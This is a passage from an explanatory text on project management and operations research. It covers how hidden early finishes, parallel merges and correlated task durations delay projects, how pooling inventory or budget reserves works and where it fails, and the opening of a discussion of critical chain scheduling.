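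Goldratt answers that such people switch between too many jobs. Someone with three ten-day jobs who works five days on each in turn, then repeats the cycle, takes 20 days from the start of each job to its end. The last job would finish on day 30 even without switching, but the first finishes on day 20 instead of day 10. Giving people fewer jobs at once fixes this, while telling them to start earlier could make it worse. Herroelen and Leus, in their summary of the theory, say only that added safety may lead activities to start later.

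Some evidence suggests that self-control problems extend to paid work. Bisin and Hyndman cite a study by Kaur and colleagues (2010) in which workers were willing to accept contracts with worse terms than they could have had, to make themselves more productive. This suggests that some employees know they have such problems and try to limit them. It does not show how often they start tasks late, since a worker can be productive all week and still leave one task until Friday.

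## Why delays are passed on and early finishes are lost

Slow work and late starts use up the margin inside a single task. A project can also lose time between tasks, even when everyone starts promptly and works at full speed. A late task delays the work that depends on it, but finishing early helps only if the next task can start early too.

### Where parallel tasks meet

Suppose the new billing system can go live only when the programmer has finished the bank connection and a colleague has finished the invoices. Each task has a 50% chance of being ready on the planned day. If delays in the two tasks are unrelated, the chance that both are ready is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. With five such tasks, it is about 3%. In an example from GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, two testing paths each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, and the milestone that follows has only a 36% chance.

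Running two tasks side by side also raises the average time to finish, because both are done only when the slower one is. Suppose each task is equally likely to take 8, 10 or 12 days, so the average is 10. Of the nine equally likely combinations, the slower task takes 8 days in one, 10 days in three and 12 days in five, so finishing both takes 10.9 days on average.

| Tasks in parallel | All on time, if each has a 50% chance | All on time, if each has an 80% chance | Average finish, if each takes 8, 10 or 12 days |
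|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | Day 10.0 |
| 2 | 25% | 64% | Day 10.9 |
| 3 | 13% | 51% | Day 11.3 |
| 5 | 3% | 33% | Day 11.7 |

PERT adds up the average durations along the longest path and takes the total as the project's average length. This is an underestimate when paths meet, because the work that follows must wait for the slowest path, and days saved on the others don't offset its delays. Trietsch and Baker call the underestimate the Jensen gap, after Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average time at which the last path finishes is no earlier than the latest of the paths' average finish times.

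The gap is small when one path is much longer than the rest, and large when several paths have similar average lengths and very uncertain durations. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a real project of this kind, in which PERT would have led the manager to think the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor. Planners can now avoid the error by simulation. A computer draws a random duration for every task, works out when the project would finish, and repeats this many times. This corrects the forecast but does not shorten the project.

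Local margins must be large to protect against this effect. For an 80% chance that five unrelated jobs are all ready, each job needs a nearly 96% chance of being ready. If all five were like the billing job, each would need an allowance of about 41 days, compared with the 20 days that give a single job an 80% chance.

### Five tasks in a row

When tasks follow one another, early finishes can offset late ones only if the work is passed on early. A chain of five tasks, each equally likely to take 8, 10 or 12 days, takes 50 days on average. If anyone who finishes in eight days keeps the work until day ten (hidden earliness), the three equally likely times become 10, 10 and 12 days. The average then rises to 10.67 days per task and 53.3 days for the chain.

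The chance of finishing within 50 days falls much further, from 60% to 13%. A single late task now makes the project miss the date, because no other task can make up for the delay.

Baker and Trietsch (2010), in *Research Notes for Appendix A*, prove that hiding early finishes raises the average duration and lowers the variance whenever some tasks would have finished early. In this example, the standard deviation of each task's duration falls from 1.6 days to 0.9. Because the tasks look more predictable, a manager who values punctuality may see this as an improvement even though the project takes longer.

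Padding increases the time lost when people hide early finishes. If everyone promises 12 days and hands over on day 12, the chain always takes 60 days and uses up the whole margin of two days per task, even if nothing goes wrong. If the programmer promises the billing job in 29 days and never delivers sooner, the average delivery is on about day 31, although the work takes 14 days on average.

Fixed start dates also waste early finishes, but not as many. Suppose the five tasks have start dates ten days apart and the customer won't accept delivery before day 50. The project can't get ahead of its plan, but it can catch up if a task that starts two days late takes only eight days.

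| What happens to early finishes | Average delivery | Chance of delivery by day 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The next task starts at once | Day 50.0 | 60% |
| The next task waits for its planned start date | Day 52.1 | 40% |
| Everyone takes at least 10 days | Day 53.3 | 13% |
| Everyone takes 12 days | Day 60.0 | 0% |

### Reasons to keep quiet

Workers generally have no incentive to report finishing early, according to Colin and Vanhoucke's *Empirical Perspective on Activity Durations for Project-Management Simulation Studies* (2015). They may start late, divide their time among several jobs, move people elsewhere or report the task as on time.

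Workers may also have a reason not to report an early finish. *Work More Tomorrow*, a paper on incentives in projects, counts workers' attempts to protect themselves from shorter future deadlines as part of Parkinson's law. Suppose a worker is allowed ten days for a task and takes longer one time in three. If the worker reports finishing in eight days and the manager makes that the new allowance, the worker will miss it two times in three. The worker is therefore safer not reporting the early finish unless the manager rewards it or promises to leave the allowance alone.

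Often nobody could have used the time saved by an early finish. If the tester is busy with another project until Monday, a program that is ready on Thursday is no more useful than one that is ready on Monday, and the programmer does no harm by spending Friday on improvements. But people who repeatedly see their early work sit untouched have little reason to hurry the next time, when finishing early might help.

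The next task may also have to wait for a second task running in parallel with the first. If the two parallel tasks each take 8, 10 or 12 days, hiding every early finish raises the average wait for both from 10.9 days to 11.1. This is only a third of the loss on a single task, because most early finishes would have been lost anyway while the next task waited for the slower of the two.

A fixed start date can be sensible when it is expensive to keep people and equipment waiting. Suppose a crane is needed after a task that is equally likely to take 8, 10 or 12 days, and the project pays for the crane from the day it is booked. Booking it for day 8 instead of day 10 brings the project forward by two-thirds of a day on average, but adds one and a third days of idle crane time. If the crane costs $1,000 a day, the earlier booking saves money only if each day of project delay costs more than $2,000.

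Trietsch and Baker give a general rule for setting start dates. Let a be the daily cost of keeping one task's people and materials on the project, A the sum of these costs over all tasks, and b the cost of each day's delay beyond the due date. The planner should set each task's start date so that it has about an a/(A + b) chance of determining when the project finishes. The planner should therefore accept a higher chance that the start date holds up the project when the task uses expensive equipment. The rule also implies that a project that never wasted an early finish would probably be spending too much on keeping people and machines on standby.

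### Deadlines and bonuses

If people work to their deadlines, a project manager has to decide which deadlines to tell them. In *Parkinson's Law and Its Implications for Project Management*, Gutierrez and Kouvelis (1991) modeled this decision by combining random completion times with a formal version of Parkinson's law. They examined what managers should tell subcontractors and which deadlines they should set for tasks in series or in parallel. According to *Research Notes for Appendix A*, they also compared expected project lengths under several deadline rules and several assumptions about how work expands.

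An example, separate from their model, shows why the choice matters. Two subcontractors work one after the other, and each needs 8, 10 or 12 days. The first hands over its work as soon as it finishes. The second never finishes before its deadline, but works at full speed if time is short.

| Deadline given to the second subcontractor | Average finish |
|---|---|
| Day 20, whatever happens | Day 20.9 |
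| Ten days after it starts | Day 20.7 |
| Whichever of these comes first | Day 20.4 |

The best of these rules tightens the deadline when the first task finishes early but does not relax it when the task finishes late. A deadline of eight days would lower the average further, to 20, but only because the example assumes that pressure does no harm. Productivity tends to fall when clients cut estimates too far, as the evidence on negotiated estimates showed. Subcontractors may also stop believing a manager whose deadlines keep proving false.

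Telling people how much time they can spare on a parallel task can delay the project. Suppose one task takes 4, 5 or 6 days and runs beside another that takes 8, 10 or 12, with each duration equally likely. The short task normally has no effect on the finish, which averages 10 days. If the manager tells the short task's subcontractor that day 10 is soon enough, and the work expands to fill that time, the project can no longer finish early when the long task takes only 8 days. The average rises to 10.67 days. A deadline of day 8 would avoid this and still leave the subcontractor at least two spare days.

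The alternative is to make early delivery worthwhile. Chen and Hall (2021), in *Incentive schemes for resolving Parkinson's Law in project management*, argue that projects suffer because people who finish early don't deliver their work before the deadline, so it cannot offset late work elsewhere. They treat this as a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people serve their own interests by doing what the organizer wants. Such rules are called incentive compatible.

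A bonus for finishing early has to exceed what the worker expects to lose if the manager responds by shortening later allowances. If missing a deadline costs the worker $600, and a shorter allowance raises the chance of a miss from one in three to two in three, the worker loses an extra $200 on average. A bonus of less than $200 would therefore not be enough, even if the manager shortened only one future allowance. But the bonus also rewards people for giving higher estimates, much as the bonus for accurate predictions did in the company described earlier. And unless the next task can start early, the manager pays for time that the project cannot use.

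Even a good scheme of this kind may leave many projects late. *Work More Tomorrow* reports from computations that present bias can explain a significant part of project delay that Parkinson's law does not. Its scheme, which targets present bias, leaves fewer projects late than the most widely used benchmark scheme and costs less. The advantage grows with project size. These results come from theory and computation, so they depend on whether real workers behave like those in the model.

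### The Parkinson distribution

If people hide early finishes, project records should contain too few early finishes and too many tasks completed exactly on time. Trietsch and colleagues describe this pattern with the Parkinson distribution. Let Y be a task's real duration and e its estimate. If Y is greater than e, the recorded duration is Y. If Y is less than e, the recorded duration is e with probability q, and Y otherwise.

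The fraction q is the share of early tasks that workers report as on time. In the chain of five tasks, hiding early finishes adds 2q/3 days to each task. If workers hide half of their early finishes and hand over the work when they report it finished, the chain takes 51.7 days.

The researchers assumed that the real durations are lognormal. To test this, they took the logarithm of each task's recorded duration divided by its estimate, sorted the results and plotted them against the values a bell curve would produce. If the assumption is right, the points should lie close to a straight line.

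Trietsch and Baker show the result for a residential construction project. At first, the correlation between the points and the straight line was 0.958 (R² = 0.918), below the 0.987 needed to pass the test with a sample of that size. Many points lay at exactly zero, meaning those tasks had taken exactly the estimated time.

The researchers removed these points. This left some early tasks missing, so they also removed enough late ones to restore the balance. To allow for rounding, they averaged the positions of tied values. R² rose to 0.990, and the data passed the test easily. Without the correction for rounding, the data would have passed narrowly.

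Removing the worst-fitting points improves almost any fit, so the higher R² is only modest evidence that workers hid early finishes. The cluster of tasks at exactly the estimated time is stronger evidence, but slow work or a last-minute rush could also produce it, as with the one-hour software tasks. A worker might also pass on the result early and log it later, in which case the project loses nothing.

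Differences between organizations and managers suggest that habits matter. No activity finished early in the family of nine projects mentioned earlier, which all had the same manager. The estimates were too optimistic, so early finishes should have been rare, but the durations varied so much that there should have been some. In another organization, hidden earliness was moderate overall but significantly more common under one of its six managers. Some of the data are crude, however. *Research Notes for Appendix A* explains that the estimates for the family of five projects were in whole months and nearly all the actual durations were in weeks.

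Colin and Vanhoucke later applied the same method to a public database of 51 projects, most of them in construction. Only 24 projects, with 1,881 activities in total, had complete enough records. The Parkinson distribution with lognormal durations was consistent with 13 of these projects (54%), and the tests rejected it for the other 11. Of the 13, one project, a barn for young cattle, fitted a lognormal distribution without correction. Ten fitted after the researchers removed the on-time activities, and the other two needed the full set of corrections.

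These results give the method mixed support. The corrections clearly help, but nearly half of the projects failed the test, even though each had up to four chances to pass and a small project can pass simply because it has too few activities to reveal a poor fit. The method is a reasonable starting point for a planner who has past records to check it against, but it is not a general law of task durations.

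In one of the 13 projects, an urban development, 14 of the 71 activities finished early, 35 exactly on time and 22 late. If every on-time report concealed an early finish, q would be 35 out of 49, or 71%. The true figure is probably lower, since some activities must have taken exactly the estimated number of days. The project took 360 working days instead of 291, although more than two-thirds of its activities were early or on time.

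### How far delays travel

A delay affects later tasks only if it exceeds the delayed task's "free float", the time the task can slip without holding up any task that follows. *Activity networks determine project performance* (2022) treats such delays as events that could start a cascade, and analyses them with percolation theory, which describes when local connections join up across a whole network.

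In the model, cascades of delays tend to die out when the share of links that transmit a delay is below a threshold, and can spread through the project when it is above. The threshold equals one divided by the average number of links per activity. At that point, each delayed activity delays one other on average. If a project has two links for every activity, the threshold is one half.

*Local network growth* (2026) describes this effect in 77 construction projects worth more than ten billion dollars in total. Fewer than 1% of activities had delays long enough to threaten the project's end date when the project was below the threshold, compared with as much as 15% in the worst cases above it. To use this result as a warning, a manager would need to estimate in advance how many links will transmit delays. Still, it suggests that spare time between tasks can protect more than the next task if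 it keeps the project below the threshold.

Santolini, Ellinas and Nicolaides (2020), in *Uncovering the fragility of large-scale engineering project networks*, looked for cascades in 14 projects and found that when one activity deviated from its planned duration, activities up to four steps downstream tended to deviate too. Projects whose deviations stayed in small clusters had fewer late activities. In poorly performing projects, the largest deviations tended to occur in activities that a lot of other work depended on.

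The researchers interpret this as deviations spreading from one activity to the next. But they measured durations, and a late start does not by itself make the next activity take longer. A shared crew or a difficult site could lengthen neighbouring activities without delay passing between them. They also counted early and late deviations together, so the study can't show whether delays spread further than time savings.

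Start dates provide a more direct test, which suggests that early finishes are not always lost. *Spreading of performance fluctuations on real-world project networks* (Pozzana, Ellinas and colleagues, 2020) compared planned and actual start dates in the construction of a highway, a data centre, a wind farm and a power network. Activities most often started exactly on plan, as they would if start dates were fixed. Most of the others started early, and only the wind farm had delays of more than a few days.

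So at least some projects can bring work forward. The start dates do not show why, since a manager may bring a task forward even if the one before it has not finished early. Pozzana and colleagues point out that a project can finish late even if most of its activities start early, because a local disruption can still spread to the end.

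## How pooling reduces the reserve needed, and when it does not

When one task follows another, an early finish can make up for a late one, provided somebody passes the work on. A pooled reserve of stock or money works the same way, because what one unit does not need can cover a shortfall in another. The pool can therefore be smaller than the sum of the local margins. How much smaller depends mainly on whether the units tend to run short at the same time.

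### Deriving the pooled reserve

Suppose two units each end the quarter needing either 10 more or 10 less than expected, with equal probability and independently of each other. Separate margins that cover every outcome total 20. The combined need is 20 above the expected level 25% of the time, at that level 50% of the time, and 20 below it 25% of the time. Covering every outcome still takes a reserve of 20, so pooling saves nothing for an organization that accepts no risk of a shortfall. But 75% of the time, the pair needs no reserve.

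The average squared distance from the expected total is (400 + 0 + 0 + 400)/4, or 200, so the standard deviation of the total is 14.1. If the two units always moved together, the standard deviation would be 20.

The general rule uses the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Take n units, each with a standard deviation of s, and let r be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their total need is

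n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s².

The first part adds up the units' own variances. The second adds r·s² for each pairing of one unit with another, and there are n(n − 1) pairings because each pair counts twice. The square root of the sum of both parts is the standard deviation, s·√(n + n(n − 1)r).

To turn this into a reserve, the planner multiplies it by z, the number of standard deviations that gives the chosen service level. If needs follow a bell curve, z is 1.28 for a service level of 90%, 1.645 for 95% and 2.33 for 99%. So

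separate margins = z·n·s

pooled reserve = z·s·√(n + n(n − 1)r).

In the organization with sixteen units, s is 10. At 95%, each unit needs a margin of 16.45, and the sixteen margins add up to 263. If needs are independent, r is 0 and the square root is 4, so a pooled reserve of 66 is enough. If r is 0.3, the expression under the root is 16 + 72 = 88, and the pool has to hold 154. If r is 1, it has to hold 263, the same as the separate margins combined.

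An organization can get much of the saving without merging everything. Four regional pools of four independent units each would hold 132 in total, achieving two-thirds of the reduction from 263 to 66.

The 95% means something slightly different in the two arrangements. With separate margins, each unit has its own 5% chance of running short in a given quarter. Sixteen independent units would therefore have four shortages every five quarters on average, and the chance that none runs short in a given quarter is only 44%. The pool runs short in one quarter out of twenty on average. To be 95% sure that no unit runs short, units with separate margins would each need a service level of 99.7% and would hold about 436 between them. But when the pool runs out, somebody has to decide which units go without.

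### Needs that rise together

The table shows how quickly the saving shrinks as the correlation between units increases. The last column gives the limit that the pooled reserve approaches as the number of units grows.

| Correlation between units | Pooled reserve for sixteen units | Share of the separate total (263) | Lowest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 104 | 40% | 32% |
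| 0.3 | 154 | 59% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 192 | 73% | 71% |
| 0.7 | 223 | 85% | 84% |
| 1 | 263 | 100% | 100% |

Dividing the pooled reserve by the separate total gives √(n + n(n − 1)r)/n, which simplifies to √(r + (1 − r)/n). Adding units shrinks the second term toward zero but does not change the first, so the ratio can never fall below √r. At a correlation of 0.3, going from sixteen units to a thousand would lower the ratio only from 59% to 55%.

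We can split each unit's surprise into a part that all units share, such as a supplier's price increase, and a part of its own. When r is 0.3, the shared part accounts for 30% of each unit's variance and has a standard deviation of about 5.5. Because it affects all sixteen units in the same way, its standard deviation across the pool is sixteen times as large, or about 88. The individual parts have a standard deviation of about 8.4 each, but they largely cancel out, and their total has a standard deviation of about 33. Most of the remaining uncertainty therefore comes from the shared part, and adding more units does not reduce that part relative to the size of the pool.

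Negative correlation would reduce the reserve needed even more than independence. A shop selling umbrellas and a shop selling sun cream might need no reserve between them. But sixteen units can't all move in opposite directions to one another. Corbett and Rajaram (2003), in *Aggregation Of Uncertainty And Multivariate Dependence*, note that costs fall to zero when the correlation between every pair of n units is −1/(n − 1), because the total then never varies. For sixteen units, that is about −0.07, the lowest common correlation possible.

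A central reserve sized for independent needs will be too small if those needs are positively correlated. If the centre holds 66 and the true correlation is 0.1, the service level is 85% instead of 95%. If the correlation is 0.3, it is 76%. A few quarters of records are hardly enough to tell these cases apart. Corbett and Rajaram cite work by Erkip and colleagues (1990) on correlations of around 0.7, among products and from one period to the next, which require considerably more safety stock than independent demand. If the needs of sixteen units had a correlation of 0.7, pooling would reduce the total reserve by only 15%.

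### The square-root law

When the needs of different places are independent, the total reserve grows with the square root of the number of places that hold it. Logistics managers call this the square-root law of locations. *Centralisation of Inventories and the “Square Root Law”* (Maister, 1976) stated it for a company that replaces several field warehouses with one, and applied it to the company's total inventory. Under this law, cutting the number of warehouses from sixteen to four halves the stock, and cutting it from four to one halves the stock again.

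But total inventory includes more than safety stock. *A Reappraisal of the Square Root Law* (1978) pointed out that earlier writers had applied the law to safety stock, while Maister tried to extend it to cycle stock, which a warehouse holds because goods arrive in batches. If a shop receives 100 umbrellas at the start of each month and sells them at a steady rate over the month, it has 50 in stock on average. It would have these 50 even if it could predict its sales perfectly, so they are not a safety margin.

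What happens to cycle stock when sixteen such shops merge depends on how the merged shop orders.

| Ordering rule | Average cycle stock in sixteen shops | Average cycle stock after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Order a month's sales each time | 800 | 800 |
| Order the most economical quantity | 800 | 200 |
| Order one truckload of 100 each time | 800 | 50 |

The most economical order quantity balances the fixed cost of placing an order against the cost of holding goods, and it rises with the square root of sales. Cycle stock follows the square root law only when order sizes are set this way.

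Safety stock can also depart from the law. The formula keeps z constant, which is appropriate if the company wants the same chance of getting through each ordering cycle without running out. Suppose it instead wants to meet 98% of demand from stock. Each of sixteen warehouses orders 34 pallets at a time, and demand while it waits for a delivery has a standard deviation of 10 pallets. Each then needs about 11 pallets of safety stock, or about 177 in total. If the central warehouse also orders 34 pallets at a time, it needs about 68, which is 38% of the old total instead of 25%. It needs a larger z because its average shortage per order still can't exceed 0.68 pallets (2% of 34), while the standard deviation of demand during each wait has risen to 40 pallets.

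Oeser (2019), in *What's the penalty for using the Square Root Law of inventory centralisation?*, compared the law's estimates with what happened in 26 companies that had reduced their number of warehouses. The estimates of total inventory were wrong by 28% on average, with large differences between companies, and mostly overstated the savings. If the law predicts that a company's stock will fall from 100 to 50, an error of that size would leave it with 64 to 70. The company would still hold much less stock than before, but if it had already closed a warehouse based on the forecast, it might not have room for the excess.

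Companies or researchers had chosen to publish these cases. The cases also concern total inventory, so they don't test the formula for safety stock alone. Oeser advises managers to use the law only if they order the most economical quantity and set safety stock as a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, and few companies do both. In *An empirical examination of the assumptions of the Square Root Law*, Oeser and Romano (2016) surveyed 280 German manufacturers and trading companies and found that most did not meet the conditions under which the law is accurate. Companies came closer to meeting them for cycle stock than for safety stock, even though people have traditionally used the law for safety stock.

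### What pooling does to cost

A smaller reserve is not an improvement if it leads to more shortages, so Eppen (1979), in *Effects of Centralization on Expected Costs in a Multi-Location Newsboy Problem*, considered the combined cost of leftovers and shortages. The title refers to a newspaper seller who must decide how many papers to buy before knowing how many customers will come. If each leftover costs h and each missed sale costs p, the seller should buy enough to meet all demand with probability p/(p + h). A leftover cost of $1 and a shortage cost of $19 give the 95% service level used above.

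At these prices, leftovers and shortages have an expected cost of about $20.60 a quarter for each of the sixteen units, or $330 in all. If the units' needs are independent, a single pool reduces the total to about $83, with leftover and shortage costs each falling by about 75%. If the needs have a correlation of 0.3, the pool costs $194, and at a correlation of 1 it costs $330, the same as separate reserves.

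Eppen proved that separate stocks cost more than a central one in this model, and that the saving depends on how correlated the demands are. If the demands are identical and uncorrelated, the cost of a pool grows with the square root of their number. The proof assumes that demand at each location follows a bell curve. Corbett and Rajaram showed that, for broad classes of other distributions, pooling still saves more when demands are less positively related, although the square-root rule doesn't carry over.

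The model also leaves out the cost of creating the pool. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Pooling Risks*, a company that merges warehouses may have to build a more sophisticated facility, close the old ones, move the stock and relocate workers. If these costs are high enough for each location, a central warehouse costs more than not pooling.

### Extreme needs

If needs follow a bell curve, a need five standard deviations above the average practically never occurs. Some needs follow distributions with much heavier tails, such as a power law, in which the chance that a need exceeds a large amount x is proportional to 1/x^α. Extreme needs are more common when the exponent α is smaller.

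Bimpikis and Markakis, in *Inventory Pooling under Heavy-Tailed Demand*, calculated the gain from pooling for stable distributions. This family has a parameter α, which is 2 for the bell curve and below 2 for members with power-law tails. The total need of n independent units with such a distribution has the same shape as a single unit's need but is n^(1/α) times as wide. Separate margins add up to n times one margin, so they exceed the pooled reserve by a factor of n/n^(1/α), or n^((α−1)/α). Pooling reduces expected cost by the same factor.

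| α | Gain from pooling sixteen units | Pooled reserve as a share of the separate total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (bell curve) | 4.0 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 1.2 | 1.6 | 63% |
| Close to 1 | 1.0 | 100% |

When α is 1.5, pooling sixteen units cuts the reserve needed by a factor of 2.5 rather than 4. Pooling works because high and low needs roughly cancel, but fifteen units that each need slightly less than expected can't offset one that needs fifty times its usual amount.

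Ordinary power laws have the same tails as stable distributions but a different shape near the middle, so the savings from pooling in simulations did not match the theorem exactly. Pooling saved slightly more than the theorem predicts when α was 1.1 or 1.2, but clearly less when α was between 1.5 and 1.9. At 1.5, it reduced costs by a factor of 1.6 for ten locations and 1.9 for twenty, while the theorem predicts 2.2 and 2.7. For lognormal demand, which has a lighter tail than any power law, the factors were 1.9 and 2.5. For a bell curve, they are 3.2 and 4.5.

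Heavy-tailed demand reduces the gain from pooling even when impossibly large orders are excluded. This matters because a stable distribution with α below 2 has infinite variance, while no real shop faces infinite demand. When Bimpikis and Markakis cut off their power laws at five times the average demand, fifty locations gained a factor of between 2.4 and 3.3, depending on α, compared with 7.1 for a bell curve.

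Their evidence for such tails comes mostly from books, films and shoes. They cite estimated exponents of 1.2 for book sales at Amazon and between 1 and 1.4 for books in Italy. Their own analysis gave 1.04 for the number of ratings films received on Netflix and 1.38 for a year's sales of 626 similar sneakers at a North American retailer. The sneaker sales were compatible with a power law, and a test clearly rejected the bell curve.

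These exponents describe how sales vary from one product to another, so they are a reasonable guide to the uncertainty about a new book before it goes on sale. But a book that sells unexpectedly well in one city will probably sell well in others, so sixteen shops stocking the same title would not meet the theorem's assumption of independent demand. The formula fits better if a printer keeps spare capacity for sixteen unrelated titles. It may also apply to a fund for IT projects, since their cost overruns seem to follow a power law.

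The duration of the billing job from the first section is lognormal with a milder tail, so less of the gain from pooling is lost. Suppose a company pays by the day for sixteen unrelated jobs of this kind. If it budgets for each job separately at the 90% level, the margins add up to about 240 days above the mean. A single budget with a 90% chance of covering all sixteen jobs needs a margin of about 75 days, so pooling reduces the total margin by a factor of a little over 3.

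### When the pool should hold more

Pooling can also raise the amount worth holding, even though it can't raise the expected cost of leftovers and shortages if the pool chooses the best amount. Gerchak and He (2001), in *On the Relation Between the Benefits of Risk Pooling and the Variability*, explain that this cost can't rise because the pool could always hold exactly what the units held before.

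Suppose two shops each have an independent 40% chance that one customer will ask for an expensive spare part. Stocking a part costs $45, and missing a sale costs $100. A shop on its own would spend $45 to avoid an expected loss of $40, so it stocks nothing. Together, the shops have a 64% chance of at least one customer. A shared part avoids an expected loss of $64, so it is worth buying. Total stock rises from zero to one, while the expected cost falls from $80 to $61.

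Pooling can sometimes increase inventory. Gerchak and Mossman described an example in *On the Effect of Demand Randomness on Inventories and Costs* (1992). Yang and Schrage showed in *Conditions that cause risk pooling to increase inventory* (2009) that this can happen with any demand distribution that has a long right tail.

Most project tasks have distributions like that. The billing job has a 65% chance of finishing within 13.8 days, slightly less than its mean. A company that budgets 13.8 days separately for each of sixteen such jobs sets aside about 220 days in total. But the mean total is 226 days, and a pooled budget needs about 240 days to have the same 65% chance of being enough. A single job usually takes less than its mean because rare, very long cases raise the mean. Among sixteen jobs, a few will nearly always be long, and the pooled budget has to allow for them.

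Gerchak and He remark in passing that pooling always reduces inventory if the planner starts from a service level. This is true for a bell curve and any level above 50%, but the billing jobs are a counterexample to the general claim. The danger is greatest in organizations that have been planning at low service levels. Their local margins may be so small that if they merge them and then cut the total, expecting pooling to save money, the pooled reserve will run short most of the time.

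### One site, one disruption

Merging sixteen warehouses into one also means that a single fire or flood can destroy the whole reserve. Suppose each site has a 2% chance of closing during a quarter, independently of the others. With sixteen sites, there is a 28% chance that at least one closes, but the company will almost never lose more than two or three. With one site, it has a 2% chance of losing everything. The average loss is 2% of the stock in both cases, but the standard deviation of the loss is 3.5% of the stock with sixteen sites and 14% with one. Pooling therefore multiplies the standard deviation by four, the square root of sixteen.

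In *Centralization versus decentralization*, Schmitt, Sun and colleagues (2015) analysed where to keep stock when supply, demand or both are uncertain. If only supply is uncertain, they favour spreading stock over several sites because this makes costs less variable. If only demand is uncertain, centralization is better, as Eppen found. When both are uncertain, they conclude that a company that dislikes risk should typically keep its stock in separate places, though a company that cares only about average cost has less reason to do so.

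Units can get most of both benefits by keeping their stock where it is, sharing their records, and sending goods to whichever unit runs short. This practice, called transshipment, pools the right to use the stock. If goods can arrive quickly enough, the total reserve can be about as small as in a central warehouse, and a fire at one site destroys only that unit's share.

The drawback is the cost of moving goods between units. INSEAD Knowledge reports that two operations researchers compared the two kinds of pooling as the number of locations grows, including the costs of a central site, which earlier studies had usually left out. They found that transshipment was cheaper as long as sending an item between locations cost less than five times as much as shipping it from a central hub. Transfers between units compare even better when the reserve is money, because moving it from one department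 to another costs almost nothing.

The same analysis found that if a company forms several smaller pools, it should put highly variable locations together. Suppose there are four independent locations, two with a standard deviation of 20 and two with a standard deviation of 10. At a service level of 95%, the company needs a total reserve of 74 if each pool combines a high-variability location with a low-variability one, and 70 if the two high-variability locations share one pool and the other two share the second. The difference is modest, but it goes against the natural idea of using a steady location to balance a variable one.

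### Projects whose tasks all run late

Time is harder to pool than stock, because a day saved on one task helps another only if the tasks are connected. But in a chain where people pass work on promptly, one block of spare time can protect every task. If the tasks' durations were independent, this block could be small relative to a long project. A chain of 100 tasks averaging 10 days each, with standard deviations as large as their means, would take 1,000 days on average, with a standard deviation of 100 days.

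Trietsch and Baker doubt that real projects are so predictable. In their model from the first section, each task has a duration of Y = B·X, where X is specific to the task and B is a productivity factor shared by the whole project. If B is 1.2, every task takes 20% longer. The table shows the standard deviation of the project's length, as a percentage of its mean, under the two assumptions. The project is a chain of tasks in which X is as variable as in the example above, and B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

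| Tasks in the chain | Independent tasks | Tasks with a shared factor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 60% |
| 16 | 25% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 32% |
| 400 | 5% | 30% |

The uncertainty never falls below the 30% that comes from B, however many tasks there are, which is the √r limit again. The correlation between any two tasks in this example is only 0.08, which a planner could easily overlook in the records of a single project, yet at 100 tasks it makes the spread more than three times what it would be if the tasks were independent. Trietsch and Baker call vanishing buffers on large projects the "most pernicious" result of assuming independence, and any buffer-sizing rule that makes this assumption will have the same fault.

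Trietsch and colleagues confirmed, using field data on projects from several sources, that this shared-factor model can describe how tasks in the same project depend on one another. In the family of five projects, three had total durations that were too extreme for independent tasks, two far too short and one far too long. Biased estimates would have pushed all five in the same direction, so the independence assumption was the main problem.

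In the family of nine projects, eight would have missed their 90% due dates. Trietsch and Baker found that consistently optimistic estimates contributed more to these misses than the assumption that tasks were independent. If the estimates had been unbiased and the tasks independent, the chance of results this far off would have been below one in 2,000.

Biased estimates do more harm to a pool than to separate local margins. Suppose each of the sixteen units underestimates its expected need by 5, half a standard deviation. A unit with its own margin of 16.45 still has 11.45 left for bad luck, and its service level drops from 95% to 87%. In the pool, the errors add up to 80, more than the entire reserve of 66, and the service level drops from 95% to 36%. A centre that merges the local margins and keeps only a quarter of the total removes the part that was compensating for poor estimates, even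 if the units' needs are independent.

The remedy is to compare past estimates with actual results. For each of the nine projects, Trietsch and Baker used the other eight as its history, which corrected the bias and showed how much the average overrun varied between projects. The 90% due dates would then have held for eight of the nine. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small and favorable. All nine projects had the same manager and came from the same organization, and some of the "history" may have taken place after the project it was used to predict.

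A shared factor also seems to affect spending. Trietsch and Baker point to project data in which spending, like time, fits a lognormal distribution with a common factor, and in which late projects also tended to overspend. A company that keeps separate reserves of time and money should therefore expect the same projects to draw on both.

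## How critical chain scheduling moves margins into a shared buffer

Critical chain scheduling takes the safety margin out of each task and puts part of it into a shared buffer at the end of the project. Goldratt had earlier advised factory managers to concentrate on whatever limits the output of the whole plant, and he applied that advice to projects in the novel *Critical Chain*, which introduced the method. *A critical look at critical chain project management* (Raz, Barnes and Dvir, 2003) explains that the planner begins with an ordinary list of tasks, estimates and dependencies, and later reschedules the project with shorter estimates. Most of the ideas are older than the novel. *Why a Critical Path By Any Other Name Would Smell Less Sweet?* (Trietsch, 2005) compares Goldratt to the person who first attached an eraser to a pencil, since both combined existing parts into something useful.

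### Cutting the estimates

Suppose a project has sixteen tasks in a row, each with a safe estimate of 10 days, so an ordinary plan takes 160 days. A critical chain planner cuts each estimate to 5 days, which should give each task about a 50% chance of finishing on time. This shortens the chain to 80 days.

Halving an estimate gives a 50% estimate only if people have padded by the right amount. In the billing job, half of the 90% estimate is 14.5 days, which the programmer has a 67% chance of meeting. If the programmer had instead given the median of 10 days, half would be 5 days, which they would have a 20% chance of meeting. Filiatrault and Peterson (2000), in *Five behaviors that can reduce schedule risk*, add that some tasks, such as letting paint dry, take a fixed time. They also ask whether estimates still have as much padding once they have been cut to meet an outside deadline.

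The consultant Larry Leach, a leading advocate of the method, defends the assumption that estimates are padded. In *Critical Chain Project Management Improves Project Performance* (Leach, 1999), he argues that people avoid optimistic estimates because they dislike being late, and that if most estimates were too low, nearly all projects would finish late. But estimates can be too low, as they were in Trietsch and Baker's family of nine projects, so a planner should compare past estimates with actual results before halving new ones.

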